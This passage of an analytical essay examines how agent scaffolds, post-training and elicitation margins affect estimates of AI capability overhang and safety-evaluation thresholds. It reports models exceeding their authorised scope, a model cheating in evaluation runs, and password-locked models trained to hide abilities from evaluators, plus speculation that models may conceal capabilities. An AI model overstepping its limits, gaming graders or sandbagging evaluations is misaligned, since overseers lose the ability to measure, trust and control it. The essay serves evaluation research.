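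The model also affects how much freedom people can safely give an agent. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If that result carries over to real work, users could relax the scaffold's restrictions when they use a better-trained model.

Cost is easier to measure, and some scaffolds use many times more tokens than others for the same result. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 of tokens a day at list prices, so a scaffold that halved token use would save $1,200 a day for that researcher, even if it solved no more tasks.

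### Whether organisations or models set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Chen and Stratton's results fit this view well. If reviewers are already the bottleneck, an agent that writes code faster mostly lengthens their review queue.

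The opposing view is that organisations are slow to rely on AI because it isn't yet good enough, and that better models would change this. METR's pilot supports this view, since people with a newer model worked much faster on the same task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A faster approval process would not fix the quality of that work.

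The review bottleneck is partly a quality problem. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A model that made fewer mistakes would reduce reviewers' work without the firm having to reorganise, and tooling that caught mistakes before a person saw them could do the same. Firms could find out which helps more by changing only the model, then only the tooling, and measuring review times after each change.

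## What the results imply for estimates of capability overhang

If firms are slow to use AI, existing models could do more for them than they do now. OpenAI calls this gap a capability overhang. Forecasters and safety researchers usually mean something else by the term, and an estimate of one kind of overhang is a poor guide to the others.

### Three kinds of overhang

A scaffold overhang is ability that better software would bring out without changing the model's weights. Christiano argued in 2023 that low spending on agents might be leaving large gains of this kind unrealized. A post-training overhang is ability that further training would bring out, and it covers most of what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". An adoption gap is ability that people could already use in existing products but mostly don't.

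OpenAI's 2026 publications are about the adoption gap. *Ending the Capability Overhang* uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how most people use them. *AI for self empowerment* compares what AI can do with the value people get from it, which is harder to measure than use.

OpenAI's main evidence is a count of reasoning tokens. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of the paid product for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% a reasoning model.

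These figures measure how much work the model does, and someone with simple questions may not need it to do more. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought OpenAI talked of a gap to avoid admitting that many people can't think of a use for ChatGPT on an average day. OpenAI also compared heavy and light users on the same plan, so the sevenfold difference between them doesn't measure what a better scaffold would add.

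"Overhang" also has an older meaning, which Jones used in *Are we in an AI overhang?*: a period in which people could build transformative AI but nobody has realised that they can. Experiments on existing models can't settle whether we are in such a period, because the question concerns models that don't exist yet.

### Converting a scaffold's gain into months

One way to measure a scaffold overhang is to estimate how long new models would take to deliver the same gain. If a scaffold multiplies a model's time horizon by m, and horizons double every d months, the scaffold is worth d × log₂(m) months of model progress. METR has found a long-run doubling time of about seven months and a more recent one of about four. A scaffold that multiplies the horizon by 1.5 is therefore worth about four months at the slower rate and about two at the faster one.

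In METR's comparison on Opus 4.5, Claude Code and a simple loop performed about equally, which puts the horizon multiplier m near 1 and the gain near zero. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) considers it unlikely that pairing Codex with the model made for it would more than double the horizon, so a rough ceiling on that gain is four to seven months, or roughly one doubling time.

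The wrong scaffold can also reduce a model's performance. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold but less than an hour in Codex. The difference equals at least six months of progress at the faster rate or ten at the slower one, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

Most experiments report success rates instead of horizons, but METR's fitted curve links the two. On that curve, the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), rise by β every time the horizon doubles. Dividing a scaffold's change in log-odds by β gives log₂(m), where m is the factor by which the scaffold multiplies the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of about 30 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 42 minutes at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.57.

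METR's tooling raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38%. That adds 0.36 to the log-odds, or 0.63 doublings, which would take 2.5 months at the faster rate. The table applies the same calculation to three other comparisons from earlier sections. The figures in brackets are rough 95% ranges that allow for chance variation in the scores and treat the two scores in each comparison as independent.

| Comparison | Change in score | m | Months if d = 4 | Months if d = 7 |
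|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tooling over its basic scaffold, GPT-4 | 30% to 38% | 1.5 | 2.5 (0 to 5) | 4.4 (0 to 9) |
| SWE-agent over a command line, GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0% to 18.0% | 2.0 | 4 (1 to 7) | 7 (1 to 13) |
| OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% to 66.4% | 2.0 | 4 (2 to 6) | 7 (4 to 10) |
| OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% to 77.6% | 1.1 | 0.3 (−2 to 2) | 0.6 (−3 to 4) |

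Scores in mini-SWE-agent provide a check on these numbers. They rose from 52.8% to 76.8% in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Under the conversion, this rise equals 1.9 doublings, or one every 4.7 months, which is between METR's two rates.

OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised the score from 5% to 30%. On the same scale, that gain equals about six times as many months as the gain from METR's tooling, though it is only three times as large in percentage points. The ratio of six does not depend on β or d, but it is probably too high, because METR spent little time on prompts for the raw model.

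The conversion assumes that the tasks in a benchmark are all about the same length. If they vary widely, it takes a larger change in the horizon to move the score by the same amount, so the table's figures are too low. The conversion also takes β and d from METR's software tasks, and horizons may grow at a different pace in other kinds of work.

The conversion, like compute-equivalent gain, fails on tasks that a bare model can't attempt. If a model scores zero without web access and 40% with it, m is infinite, so the baseline needs to be an agent with the basic tools for the job. A single m can also mislead if a scaffold helps only with long tasks, because the gain then depends on which success rate the evaluator chooses.

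Grading choices can matter as much as the scaffold. METR found that seven of its tasks were faulty and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated in 14 runs. Dropping those tasks and counting the cheating as success would raise the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, a change worth as many months as the largest scaffold effects in the table. The newest models' horizons are also hard to measure. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter from METR said Opus 4.6's horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately because METR has too few long tasks.

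### The 2025 debate

The best-known recent argument over the size of the overhang took place on the forum LessWrong in 2025. In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Gabriel, who had studied openly available models at the AI company Conjecture, argued that companies were moving to new models before they understood the old ones. Most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after OpenAI released it. He thought current models also had a lot of untapped ability, because far more research goes into improving the newest models than into studying any old one.

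Gabriel worried about the many safety policy proposals that rely on a "red line", a level of ability at which developers must stop or add protections. If testers see only part of what a model can do, the model may be well past the line by the time they notice. He also thought people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist, so their estimates of the overhang would be too low.

Some commenters supported him with examples of agents failing at long tasks in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals on computers. One commenter blamed many of the mistakes in both on poor elicitation, having seen far fewer of them in Claude Code. The commenter guessed that Claude Code's scaffold had received at least ten times as much work, and also quoted Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude ran a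 small shop. Anthropic thought that better scaffolding could fix many of Claude's mistakes in that experiment.

That evidence doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. The same commenter noted that Anthropic had also given its models more reinforcement learning for coding than for running a shop. Anthropic also explained that by improved "scaffolding" it meant additional tools and training, so some of the expected improvement would come from changing the weights.

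The main reply was that scaffolds had a poor record compared with waiting for better models. A commenter pointed out that METR's extensive work on its agents had gained less than waiting six months for companies to improve their post-training would have. Claude Opus 4 also did nearly as well on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold as with a better one. The commenter doubted that even the best scaffold available three years later would help AI Village's agents more than waiting six months for a new model.

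METR's experiment is weaker support for this than it looks. METR measured the large gain from post-training against GPT-4's base model, but OpenAI had already post-trained the version it first released in March 2023. A user who waited for the June version would have gained only the difference between the two releases.

Converting the gains into months gives a better test. Waiting six months multiplies the horizon by 1.8 if it doubles every seven months, and by 2.8 if it doubles every four. SWE-agent and OpenHands reached a factor of about 2 with older models, roughly matching a six-month wait. With Opus 4.5, OpenHands added almost nothing. The reply is therefore well supported for recent models on bug fixing. It is less well supported for open-ended work such as ProgramBench, where Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode and Claude Code still added more than 7 points to the strongest models'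 scores. But neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's own scaffolds in its time-horizon tests.

Other commenters debated whether the overhang was growing or shrinking. One thought it had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had drawn out much of the ability that was easy to reach. To set an upper limit for messy tasks, that commenter suggested assuming that a model could do as well on them as on the kinds of task its developers trained it for. Spending far more on computing for each task might give the performance otherwise expected 6 to 12 months later. Another participant objected that GPT-5's already high running cost did not show that further spending would gain little.

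One person made the more worrying suggestion that elicitation might gradually stop working as models advance, perhaps because they start to hide what they can do. The overhang would then grow even if scaffolds kept improving. This person called the argument new and did not hold it strongly.

Sceptics asked Gabriel for a task that current models failed at but could do with better elicitation. He listed methods, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, but no task, and replied that people in 2022 couldn't have listed what they learned by 2025 either. That is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test. Someone else suggested that it could be settled by testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best possible elicitation. Published SWE-bench results suggest that scaffolds alone could not make older models match newer ones over the longer periods.

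### How evaluators allow for better elicitation

A test shows what a model did in one scaffold, so its score is a lower bound on what the model could do. METR describes its time horizons as lower bounds too, as Starace noted in June 2026. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but a safety threshold depends on the absolute level of capability.

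To call a model safe, an evaluator needs an upper bound. In the example protocol that METR (2024) published, the evaluator gets one by adjusting the measured score:

1. The evaluator sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times as long.
2. The model's success rates at each level are added up to give L, and its horizon in hours is 4^L/60. A model with rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 has an L of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.
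3. The evaluator raises this figure to allow for what a larger version of the model, or some number of months of further elicitation, might achieve.
4. The developer compares the adjusted figure with thresholds for actions such as releasing the model or training a bigger one.

Suppose a threshold is eight hours and a model's measured horizon is five. A margin of 1.5 puts the model at 7.5 hours, under the threshold, but a margin of 2 puts it at 10, over the threshold. METR did not recommend a size for the margin, but offered only what it called a very conservative bound, that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale.

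METR's guidelines reduce the need for a margin by sorting failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. Spurious failures include a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. The evaluator fixes these or counts the run as a success. A failure to reason about a difficult technical idea is real, and the evaluator counts it as a failure if a good-faith effort doesn't fix it. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet tested whether failures divide this neatly.

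By November 2025, METR was relying more on forecasts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it calculated a range of possible horizons and growth rates and used a value near the top of that range. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the measured horizon. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for the kinds of catastrophe it was considering. The margin between the worst case and 20 hours covers a scaffold that multiplies the horizon by 1.5, but not one that doubles it.

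METR also asked OpenAI whether it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI assured METR that it had, but METR could not check.

The companies' policies tend to describe the margin in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists features the policies share, including an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full abilities. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under existing protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

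Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, relies more on argument. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. At higher levels of ability, the case has to cover stolen weights that someone has modified. A developer can't make that case from the model's score in one scaffold, because a thief could fine-tune the model and build a better agent around it.

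### How large the margin should be

There are good reasons for a large margin. Once a model's weights are stolen or published, people can keep improving the model for years. METR (2024) thought that full access to GPT-4's weights might give substantially stronger results than OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Breakthroughs such as reasoning training are rare but can be large, and METR's forecast explicitly excludes them. Dangerous abilities may also be less well elicited than coding, because companies have less reason to optimise models for them.

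In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task. If a model were hiding an ability like the coding one, evaluators who only improved its prompts could miss it.

More runs in the same scaffold can't rule out a capability that the scaffold fails to elicit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model poses an elevated risk. The idea extends to elicitation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evaluators have missed the method a dangerous model needs to show its ability. Such a model would pass the test at least 20% of the time, so a pass can cut the odds of danger by at most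 a factor of five, however often the test is repeated.

One reason to assume a smaller margin is that the measured effects are modest for recent models in competent scaffolds. METR also finds that agents rarely do as well in the real world as on its tests. For example, agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats its horizons as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. They can still be lower bounds on what a model could score with better elicitation, but the two errors partly cancel out.

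Large margins also delay useful models. If a developer multiplies the measured horizon by a margin of m, it acts d × log₂(m) months earlier than it would on the measured score alone, where d is the horizon's doubling time in months. A margin of two brings the decision forward by four to seven months, and a margin of ten brings it forward by 13 to 23 months. A developer that had to delay useful models for that long would be under strong pressure to weaken the test.

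The right margin for capability overhang depends on who can change the model's weights. If outsiders can use a model only through a product, a factor of 2 covers the central estimates in the table above, and a factor of 3.5 covers the top of every range. Those figures come from software tasks, so a test of less familiar abilities needs a larger margin.

If the weights might leak, the margin has to allow for further training, so these factors are too small. By the same conversion, Golubev and colleagues' training of Qwen2.5-72B, which raised its score from 11.4% to 39.0%, corresponds to a factor of about 7. A thief would probably gain less by training a leading model of 2026, which has already had much more training of this kind. Evaluators could find out how much less by fine-tuning the model themselves before testing it.
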